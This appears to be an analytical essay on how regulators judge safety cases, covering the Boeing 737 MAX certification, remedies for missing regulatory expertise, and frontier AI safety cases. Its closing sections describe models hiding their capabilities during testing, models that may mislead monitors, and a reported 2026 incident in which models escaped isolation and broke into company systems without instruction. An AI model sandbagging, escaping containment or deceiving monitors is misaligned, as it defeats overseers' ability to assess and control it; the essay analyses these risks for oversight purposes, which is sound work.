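Relying on the builders' expertise in place of the regulator's own fails when the builders share a mistaken assumption. Engineers who define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash have given little weight to smoke hoods and rear-facing seats, which would help people survive a crash. It also fails when commercial pressure changes what the builders are willing to report, or when the regulator stops checking. Mills and Reiss (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, found that trust can lead regulators to ignore warning signs. Their example is Southwest Airlines, which kept flying aircraft that had missed compulsory inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor knew.

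The regulator also cannot easily check whether its trust is justified. A food inspector who relies on restaurants to check themselves can still visit a few kitchens, but the FAA has often had nobody able to repeat even a sample of the designees' work.

The yard tractor's developer does not have a long enough record to justify this kind of trust. Osborne and Nicholson also doubt the public will accept a new technology if the regulator has assessed only the people vouching for it.

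### What MCAS did

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented test of the arrangement. To save fuel, Boeing put larger engines on a design from 1967. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large.

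The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and four times before an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

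The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It had no safety case to examine, but it still had to judge Boeing's evidence about an automatic function. Two investigations examined how it did so. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drawing on some 600,000 pages of records.

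By the time of the 737 MAX, the FAA dealt with a unit inside Boeing that had authority to approve work on its behalf. The unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. The office therefore had one engineer for every 62 people in the unit, and two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA initially let the unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans for the MAX, and delegated more as the project went on. At first it kept responsibility for accepting the safety documents on MCAS, but it later delegated that too.

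Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to how much the FAA delegated. Its members held that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved and knows what it is delegating. With MCAS, the FAA neither stayed involved nor knew what it was delegating.

### Missing knowledge

Some of the FAA's engineers had little experience of the key technical questions, and the agency had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. This mattered because the safety of MCAS depended on how pilots responded if it malfunctioned. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a malfunction within one second and respond within another three. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that.

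The four-second response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the figure for airline pilots, and traced the three-second part back to at least 1968. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. The gap was in the FAA's guidance as well as its staff's knowledge, because an inexperienced engineer who followed the guidance faithfully would have accepted Boeing's assumption.

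A reviewer trained in statistics might also have questioned how Boeing calculated the risk of an MCAS failure. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous failure was no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by one in 1,000, the chance of the aircraft being in a particular part of its range of speeds and angles, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as one in 10,000. The review's members thought the one-in-1,000 factor was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Using it here would be valid only if the failure were harmless in the rest of the range, but both accident aircraft were on ordinary departures when false readings triggered MCAS.

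### Missing information

Even experts can assess only what the maker discloses. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS and noted that if they stressed it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. One of Boeing's authorised representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with this decision.

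Boeing also changed MCAS, which it had first designed for unusual high-speed turns. In March 2016 the heads of the programme approved a version with more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

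In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, rather than the assumed four, to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and no rule required it to.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA by name and described it as new. This is compatible with the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". But Boeing had spread the description across several documents, given it to groups that did not talk to one another, and failed to update some of it after the redesign. The review's members believed that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could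 overpower the pilots' controls.

Boeing's chief engineer for the programme lacked the same information. He approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. This is a problem for any regulator that judges people instead of machines, because the FAA could have questioned him closely, found him able and honest, and still learned nothing about the flaw.

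### Pressure

Some Boeing representatives had both the knowledge and the information to identify possible problems with MCAS. In 2015 a representative asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing did not deal with either issue properly, and the 2016 concerns did not reach the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

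Pressure also came from inside the FAA. The agency's specialists objected to a change in the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, but their managers overruled them. In a February 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49 per cent of those who replied did not expect anyone to act on safety concerns, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues kept quiet. These are opinions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but the responses fit the documented cases.

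Hiring would have solved only part of this. If the FAA had doubled its 24 engineers, Boeing would still have had 31 people for each of them, and the documents would have been just as scattered. Better-qualified staff might have asked for the missing facts, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticises the FAA for asking too few questions. But for MCAS, the lack of information seems to have done more damage than the lack of skill. MCAS relied on one sensor, could override the pilot and acted again after being corrected, and an engineer would not need rare expertise to see the danger once someone had listed those features together.

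### Reforms since the crashes

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how the agency appointed an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the new version of MCAS. The new version compares readings from both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each event.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses all three problems. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical features. The Act also gives the FAA a say in who serves as a designee, penalises supervisors who interfere with designees, and authorises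 money to recruit specialists.

Evidence of the Act's effect is mixed. Experts appointed under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in a way that made retaliation harder, though still possible. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing, but also found the FAA's oversight ineffective. That was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence of whether the FAA would now catch a design flaw like the one in MCAS. A fair test would be a new design with a comparable flaw, but the public would probably hear of the flaw only if the FAA missed it.

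### Staff for automated vehicles and AI

Much less data is available on the regulators of newer machines. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, announced in February 2025 that it had cut about 4 per cent of its staff. Newspapers reported that the cuts fell heavily on the small office it had created in 2023 for automated vehicles. NHTSA replied that it was still considerably larger than a few years earlier. In an agency of several hundred people, a 4 per cent cut is a few dozen, which could leave a specialist team badly short of staff even if the agency as a whole had grown. Because American makers certify their own vehicles, such a shortage would mostly affect how quickly NHTSA recognises and investigates defects in cars already on the road.

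In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts advertised in the civil service in 2024 had gone unfilled. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 70 per cent of public bodies named skills as a barrier to using AI. These findings suggest that a regulator would struggle to recruit a machine learning specialist, but they do not measure whether its current staff could find the gap in the tractor's night-time pictures, because a department can be slow to adopt chatbots and still employ good safety engineers.

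Many EU member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, so they could not show that those authorities had the expert staff the Act requires. For medical devices, Osborne and Nicholson cite research that describes local regulators' lack of skills and knowledge as a significant barrier, but they give no numbers.

### Flaws that regulators found in time

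Regulators sometimes find serious flaws before a system goes into use. In 2009 British nuclear inspectors were examining the EPR, a French reactor design with computerised controls. They concluded that its safety systems were not independent enough of the systems that run the plant day to day, so one fault might disable both. In November the British, French and Finnish regulators published a joint statement asking for changes. The designers added a non-computerised backup to the British version years before its construction began.

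The flaw resembles the shared power supply in the tractor's case. The tractor's inspectors had specialists in computerised control, and its designers had to explain how the whole system fitted together before anyone could build it in Britain. The FAA had neither advantage with MCAS. Nobody can say whether the tractor's original design would have caused an accident, but the inspectors found the weakness by examining the argument, before a failure occurred.

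In June 2019, FAA test pilots trying out Boeing's revised software for the same aircraft in a simulator found that a fault in a flight computer could also drive the nose down, and that pilots might take too long to recover. Boeing had to change the software again. The agency had able people on that occasion, but two crashes had also given them time, access and a strong reason to look for faults. Expertise can also be ignored, as it was when Watchkeeper entered service despite its assessors' warning.

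These few cases cannot show how often regulators succeed. Suppose a regulator finds 45 of the 50 serious flaws in the designs it examines, and two of the five it misses each cause a crash. Investigators will write thousands of pages about the crashes, while most of the 45 corrections stay in confidential letters. Someone who read only the public inquiries would conclude that the regulator always fails. The investigators of the 737 MAX also knew about the crashes when they reviewed the evidence, which makes a neglected warning look more obvious than it did at the time among thousands of other documents.

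Airliners have been very safe even though their regulator lacked the expertise to check the designs in full. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that there had been only one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Downer reports that of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators identified, only 15 (12.5 per cent) came from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems. Part of the credit must go to the manufacturers, who had built similar aircraft for decades. Makers of driverless vehicles cannot yet reassure their regulators with that kind of experience.

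## How can a regulator make up for missing expertise?

Suppose the regulator that has to approve the yard tractor employs experienced safety engineers and lawyers, but nobody who has trained a neural network. It could hire someone who has, work with researchers, borrow staff from another regulator, watch the tractor in a supervised trial, rely on an outside assessor or have a language model review the assurance case. Some of these would help the regulator make its own judgement of the case, but others could replace that judgement with someone else's, as happened when the FAA left most of its design checks to the manufacturers' own engineers.

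### Hiring and training

A specialist on the staff can question the developer directly and will still be there when the developer retrains the detector. The main drawbacks are salary and training time. If a regulator has six machine learning specialists who each stay for three years and spend the first year learning how to judge a safety case, only about four will be fully useful at any time. Developers want the same people and can usually pay them more. A specialist who hopes to work for a developer may also be reluctant to turn down that developer's application.

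The regulator could instead train the safety engineers it already has. ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, discussed the lack of expertise at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports that skilled people are scarce in both safety assurance and data science, and that people with a strong background in both are extremely rare. This is another reason to review cases in teams.

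A safety engineer and a data scientist who review a case together would have to get used to each other's habits. One of ExamAI's three recommendations is a change of culture: safety engineers move from checklists to arguments, and AI developers accept the rigour of safety engineering. A short course is unlikely to achieve that and may teach an inspector only the vocabulary. The regulator could test its training by giving inspectors a case with known faults, such as the missing pictures of rain at night, and counting how many of the faults they find.

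### Working with researchers

Nicholas Hall, a specialist inspector in automation and cyber security at HSE, joined CSI:Cobot, a research project on robots that work alongside people, as its regulatory partner. He attended weekly meetings with a team of about 15 people who worked on sensing, security and simulation, according to the University of York's *Making safety assurance "regulator friendly"*. He suggested features that would tie the project's computer model of the robots to real risks. He also ran a workshop for 20 people from HSE, industry and universities.

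Hall thought he would probably have reached a similar position without the partnership, but that it got him there faster "in spite of competing demands". York helped run the research programme and has a reason to present it favourably, so Hall's modest assessment is more convincing than unqualified praise would be. But it is one person's account of what he learned, and does not show that he later judged any safety case better.

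If each weekly meeting took half a day with preparation, the project used a tenth of his working time. That would be a serious commitment for a regulator with only one such specialist. The work also puts the regulator's independence at risk, because an inspector who has helped to develop a method may find it harder to criticise a case that uses it.

### Sharing experts with other regulators

Regulators of ports, warehouses and farms will all have to judge detectors used to spot people, so they could share specialists. If four regulators each need a statistician for ten weeks a year, one post would cover them all. But they might all need that person at the same time if an accident raised doubts about a widely used detector. A shared specialist would also depend on local staff for knowledge of the site, such as where the fences are.

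Regulators can also apply some lessons from other sectors. *AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems* (Williams, 2025) describes a partnership of British, American and Australian researchers that works with Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency. Its case study is AI that monitors ships' radio channels. The partnership planned a toolkit for regulators, with advice on designing test facilities and on drawing analogies between sectors such as shipping and aerospace. A regulator would need the advice on analogies before applying lessons from radio messages to pictures of people in a yard.

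The European Union has set up a larger pool of experts, the AI Act's scientific panel. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the EU appointed 60 independent experts to it in June 2026. National authorities can consult the panel, which should help small countries most. But if its members all wrongly believe that two kinds of sensor fail independently, every authority that consults them may accept the same bad argument.

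Bringing in an outside expert is different from accepting another regulator's decision, as some countries did when they quickly recognised the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance system.

### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer tries out a system under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. ExamAI's first recommendation was to create more experimental spaces like this. Adler and Klaes found many pilot projects for automated road vehicles but few for smart manufacturing. They wanted public funding for the work because it is expensive and some of the organisations it depends on would not profit from it directly. They also pointed out that an assurance case can organise evidence but cannot generate it.

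For the tractor, the regulator might allow three vehicles to work in the yard for six months, each with a person on board who can brake. They would run for about 7,500 hours and meet someone in their path about 750 times. Even if nobody was hurt, the regulator could use the rule of three to exclude only injury rates above one per 2,500 hours, which is 40 times the target of one per 100,000. Having a person on board would also weaken the result as evidence about driverless operation.

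But the trial could be very good at revealing what the developer had overlooked. If one person in 200 fitted none of the developer's categories, the recordings would probably include about four such people, perhaps including the worker with the sheet of plywood. The regulator's staff would also see how the developer reacts to a surprise, which they could not learn from documents.

Each product in a sandbox takes a lot of staff time, so the regulator can admit only a few. Companies with confident, well-prepared teams are the most likely to apply, so what the regulator learns from them may not hold for other companies. After six months of working with a developer, officials may also want the project to succeed. The regulator can limit this risk by writing down before the trial which results would lead it to refuse approval.

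### Written standards and trade secrets

A regulator can draw on the expertise written into a good standard. Under the traditional approach for machinery, engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level according to the risk, then use a table to look up the measures required for that level. An inspector can check most of this without knowing why each measure works.

Adler and Klaes doubt that anyone can write such tables for machine learning. At the highest level, a safety function may fail only once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Learned classifiers commonly get one in 10 to one in 1,000 answers wrong, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The standards also do not state how effective each software measure must be, so nobody can show that a new measure for AI is as effective as the old one for ordinary code.

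ExamAI therefore proposed that developers use an assurance case to justify the measures they have chosen. The developer would first have to show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and then that the rest of the design limits the harm when the learned component fails. This approach suits the tractor, whose laser scanner can stop it if the detector misses someone. But it also worsens the shortage of expertise, because an inspector needs more skill to judge an argument than to check a table. ExamAI's remaining recommendation was to support the writing of standards, with incentives for universities and small companies that would otherwise struggle to justify taking part.

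The workshop also found a conflict between safety and trade secrets. A tractor's case draws on the cases of its suppliers, who may not want to reveal how their components work. One solution is to divide the case into modules and show outsiders only what each component guarantees and assumes. For example, the supplier of an infrared camera might guarantee that it detects workers, assuming that their clothes do not hide their body heat. A port that issues insulated rain suits could challenge that assumption immediately.

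But nobody outside the supplier could notice an assumption that the supplier had failed to list. Adler and Klaes point out that organisations know different things and therefore find different counterarguments, so hiding the reasoning excludes some of the people most likely to find a flaw. They regard this conflict between confidentiality and scrutiny as fundamental. The regulator could read the hidden part under a duty of confidentiality, but it would have to supply the excluded organisations' knowledge itself, and it may not have it.

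### Outside assessors

An outside assessor can supply a team of specialists within weeks. The developer usually pays, which saves public money but gives the assessor a reason to please its client. Suppose an assessor charges £150,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five years. If it rejects the developer's tractor in the first year and the developer goes elsewhere, the assessor loses £600,000 in later fees, even if its contract does not tie payment to the result. The regulator could remove this incentive by choosing the assessor itself and charging the developer a fee, but it would then need enough expertise to choose well.

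An assessor can also depend on a developer for access and equipment. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents took part. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits for running OpenAI's models, according to Stan, and OpenAI provided the credits for free. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Few assessors could have paid for the credits themselves, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

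Somebody also has to license assessors, or anyone could claim to be one. A regulator that cannot judge a neural network may also have trouble judging assessors' technical skill, though it can more easily check their independence and records. A licence is also not enough to make assessors consistent. Adler and Klaes warn that different auditors may reach different conclusions about the same assurance case, because nobody has agreed objective criteria for accepting one. A developer that can choose among licensed assessors can therefore look for the one most likely to approve its case.

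If an assessor passes the tractor and it then injures a lorry driver, the driver might seek compensation from the developer, the port or the assessor. An assessor that may have to pay has a strong reason to look for faults, but the cost of insurance could drive small assessors out of the market. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer is more tempted to find a lenient assessor.

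### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on outside assessors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) give the enacted texts. Both laws define AI broadly enough to include the tractor's detector, and the state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State designation for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI | A register of auditors who check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law |
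| Deadline for the agency | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Is it compulsory? | No developer has to hire an assessor | From the deadline, nobody may sell or carry out these audits without registering |
| Who pays? | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result | The audited company may pay reasonable compensation |
| Competence | The agency considers whether the organisation has staff with sufficient technical expertise | The auditor must assign people who together have the necessary skills |
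| Penalty | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. In early December 2026 the state therefore had no designated assessors, and the agency still had to write the criteria for them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This would add knowledge the agency probably lacks, but it also lets companies influence the criteria for their own assessors.

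Under an early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed body had certified its product, unless an injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the agency's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it, so a developer gains less from a lenient assessment. Neither law sets out when an assessor must compensate someone injured by an approved system.

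AB 1405 has useful rules on independence. Auditors may not examine their own work, and anyone who played a major part in the subject of the audit as an employee of the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit is weaker. An early version would have barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars it only while they are working on the audit. Auditors must describe their methods when they register, but they do not have to pass an examination.

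The auditor must report any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. This information would help a regulator a great deal, but the law requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company, not to the state. A regulator would need another law or the company's cooperation to see it.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. OpenAI supported both bills, although Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments under consistent national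 standards.

### Review by language models

A language model could read a long case in minutes. The case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Engineers have been trying out models on assurance cases for several years. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) used them to suggest subclaims and translate claims into logical formulas, which separate software then checked for contradictions. The models' cases were 50 to 80 per cent similar to ones that people had written. Similarity is a weak measure of quality, because a model that repeated a person's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

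Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review assurance cases. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four GSN cases, converted into structured text. Each model judged each case on four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism. They ran each test five times with each of three kinds of instruction, which produced 960 reviews, counting each criterion separately.

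The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed). Their average scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but they rarely agreed on individual scores. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is complete and about 0 when it is no better than chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. These values exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because kappa treats scores of 2 and 3 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5. Even so, a developer whose case got a 2 from one model could not expect a 2 from another.

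One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, again with 1 as the best score. Clear instructions helped a lot. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, averaged 2.92 with a plain request and 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. With the fuller instructions, the models' criticisms of the arguments scored only 3.0 to 3.55 for usefulness, near the middle of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 scored better, at 1.9, for checking structure.

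The models made some basic mistakes. The case for a drug infusion pump used the label G3 for two different claims, and Gemini reported that neither had evidence, although one did. Models also did not find all the duplicated labels, and they criticised cases for missing information that was in documents the models had not been given. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to check and refine the reviews.

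The study's ratings measure how good the reviews looked to an expert, not what proportion of the faults the models found, because nobody had a list of the real faults in each case. Nor did human reviewers examine the same cases for comparison. Current models are far more capable than those tested and would probably avoid many of these mistakes. A regulator considering a current model should test it on cases with known faults, including some that are not visible in the text. Given the full table, a model could detect that the tractor's data include no rain at night, but it couldn't take account of the fences at the other port unless someone had mentioned them.

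In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed the wider evidence to see whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about using large language models for these tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, they concluded that a definitive answer needs more research. That is a reason to run trials, but not to depend on the results yet.

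Using an AI model to write an assurance case may also remove work that helps engineers find hazards. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people produce good cases because they struggle or despite it. If engineers notice that a trailer can cut a corner because they struggled with the case, having a model write it for them may improve the document but make the tractor less safe. Bloomfield expects that engineers have to justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it.

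When a model reviews a case, the benefit depends on how the human reviewers use it. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 per cent of the faults in a case, a model finds 70 per cent, and whether one finds a fault does not affect the other's chance of finding it. Together they would find 1 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 88 per cent. If the reviewer only checks the faults the model lists, they cannot find more than 70 per cent. If the developer has already run the same model and corrected everything it found, the model may find nothing new. A reviewer who relied on it would then wrongly conclude that the case was sound.

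*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an April 2026 article about American agencies, argues that staff must rigorously review what models produce and that agencies must design their procedures to ensure this. For a safety case, an agency could, for example, have the reviewer write down their own doubts before reading the model's critique.

### Keeping the ability to disagree

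A regulator makes its own judgement if it can examine the evidence, reach a different conclusion from its advisers and defend that conclusion in an appeal. Hiring and training build these abilities most directly. Outside assessors and language models are the most likely to end up making the decision in the regulator's place, but much depends on how the regulator uses them.

| Remedy | The regulator judges for itself if | Someone else's judgement replaces its own if |
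|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training | Its staff can work through the evidence | They know the terms but defer to the developer |
| Research partnership | Its inspectors learn how a method can fail | It accepts any case that uses the partners' method |
| Shared experts | The expert joins its own review | It adopts another regulator's decision |
| Sandbox | It chooses the tests and sees the records | It sees only the developer's summary |
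| Outside assessor | It can recheck the work and overrule the assessor | A certificate settles the matter |
| Language model | Its staff also search for faults themselves | They check only the faults that the model lists |

A regulator needs far fewer people to recheck a sample of an assessor's work than to do all of it. Suppose an assessor reaches 200 conclusions about the tractor and ten are wrong. If the regulator rechecks 20 of them, chosen at random, there is a 66 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one wrong conclusion. If it rechecks 40, the chance is 90 per cent. One or two good specialists could recheck that many for several cases a year, but without them the regulator would not recognise a wrong conclusion.

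## Can developers of frontier AI make such a case, and who accepts it?

The tractor's developer can limit its case to one yard, one top speed and a minimum visibility. The developer of a frontier AI model has no such operational design domain, because the same model may draft a shipping contract and look for weaknesses in the port's computer network. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

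Engineers decide how fast a tractor can go before they build it, but the developer of an AI model finds out what the model can do by testing it after training. Users may later discover more capabilities by giving the model better instructions or tools.

The worst harms have no accident record either. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, confirming a lower rate from experience would take 30 million years without such an event. Running more copies of the model would not shorten the wait, because the limit applies to the whole deployment. The case must therefore rest on what the model can do and what would stop it from doing harm.

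### The 2024 proposal

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers write a safety case before a major decision such as a release. A separate reviewer would examine it and pass it to the decision-maker. Readers would assume the model was unsafe until the arguments convinced them otherwise.

Several developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and list the safeguards required at each one. A safety case must show that the company followed its framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Even if a company proved that a model was below every threshold, a reader could still object that the thresholds are too high.

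Developers can choose between four kinds of argument about a dangerous model:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause the harm but reliably does not.
- Deference: other AI systems have verified that it will not.

Buhl and colleagues preferred safety cases to detailed rules for frontier AI because the technology changes too fast for rules to keep up and a few well-funded companies hold most of the expertise. But they warned that somebody has to be able to review the cases. Review is slow and subjective, so a poor case may pass. A regulator that never has to specify good practice may also develop less expertise. They wrote that safety cases may be inadvisable if nobody deals with these problems, because people could rely too heavily on biased or wrong conclusions.

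A regulator would not need many reviewers. If five developers each release six models a year, and each case takes a team of eight reviewers six weeks, the reviews take 180 team-weeks a year. A team that works 45 weeks a year can do a quarter of that, so the regulator needs four teams, or 32 people. Most governments could afford them, but it would be harder to find 32 people with the right skills whom the developers have not already hired.

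### A worked inability argument

Suppose a developer wants to release a model publicly and claims that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network from start to finish. The developer needs at least four subclaims to support this claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that cannot complete a break-in cannot cause the harm | Studies of past attacks, advice from security experts | A skilled criminal may need help with only one step |
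| The model completed no break-in during testing | 300 failed attempts on practice networks | 300 attempts may be too few, or the networks unrealistic |
| The tests brought out everything the model can do | Records of the instructions, tools and time it had | Testers may have used poor tools, or the model may have held back |
| The model will stay this weak while the case is valid | Forecasts of gains from new tools and further training | Users may improve it faster than the forecast |

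The 300 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If a break-in takes ten steps, and the model has an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each one, it will complete all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average. It would then have a 75 per cent chance of failing all 300 tests. An attacker who could make 3,000 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the failures alerted the defenders. The tractor's detector doesn't face this problem, because nobody is repeatedly trying to make it fail.

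Weak elicitation is a more serious reason for doubt. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities with good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Suppose the testers used a plain instruction and basic tools, and a user later finds better ones that raise the model's chance at each step from 50 to 80 per cent. Its chance of completing all ten steps rises 110-fold, to 0.8¹⁰, or about one in nine. The developer should therefore report how often the model completed each step, because a reader told only that all 300 attempts failed could not see how close the model was to succeeding.

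OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which would miss much of what a model can do with tools. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company says it now wants assessors to disclose the system they tested, its tools, their elicitation methods, the resources available and their checks on the results. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Both policies are sensible, but a reviewer cannot tell from either how far a model's true ability might exceed the lower bound.

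Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, as well as some further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

More tests of the same kind cannot rule out that a model is hiding what it can do. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) deals with models that hide their capabilities and covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A model that cannot break into a network and one that pretends it cannot would both fail all 300 attempts, so the result doesn't distinguish them, just as the yard trials could not distinguish a detector of people from a detector of reflective strips. The developer needs other evidence, such as the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, and grounds to believe this reasoning would reveal the pretence.

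*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 approach to frontier models. Under this approach, the developer must dismiss each of these doubts or accept it as residual. Even a small residual doubt can push the risk over the limit. Suppose reviewers are 99 per cent confident that the model lacks the ability, and that if they are wrong, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year. Even if the model poses no risk when they are right, the overall chance is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 a year. That is a hundred times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustration. To meet the limit, the reviewers would have to be 99.99 per cent confident, and 300 failed attempts are far too few to justify that.

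The limit was only an illustration, and a developer could defend a less demanding one. But the calculation suggests that an inability argument works best when a model is obviously far too weak to cause the harm.

### When the model has the ability

Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to become less useful as models improved. Internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in 2026 showed how quickly that could happen for cyberattacks. The models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting those rules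 after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

A developer in that position has to argue from control instead, usually by keeping the model in a closed environment and monitoring what it does. The developer cannot simply multiply the failure rates of the containment and the monitors, just as the tractor's developer could not for two sensors that shared a power supply. A model that can find a gap in the containment may also be good at misleading the monitors, and it may search for the gap, which a faulty power supply does not do.

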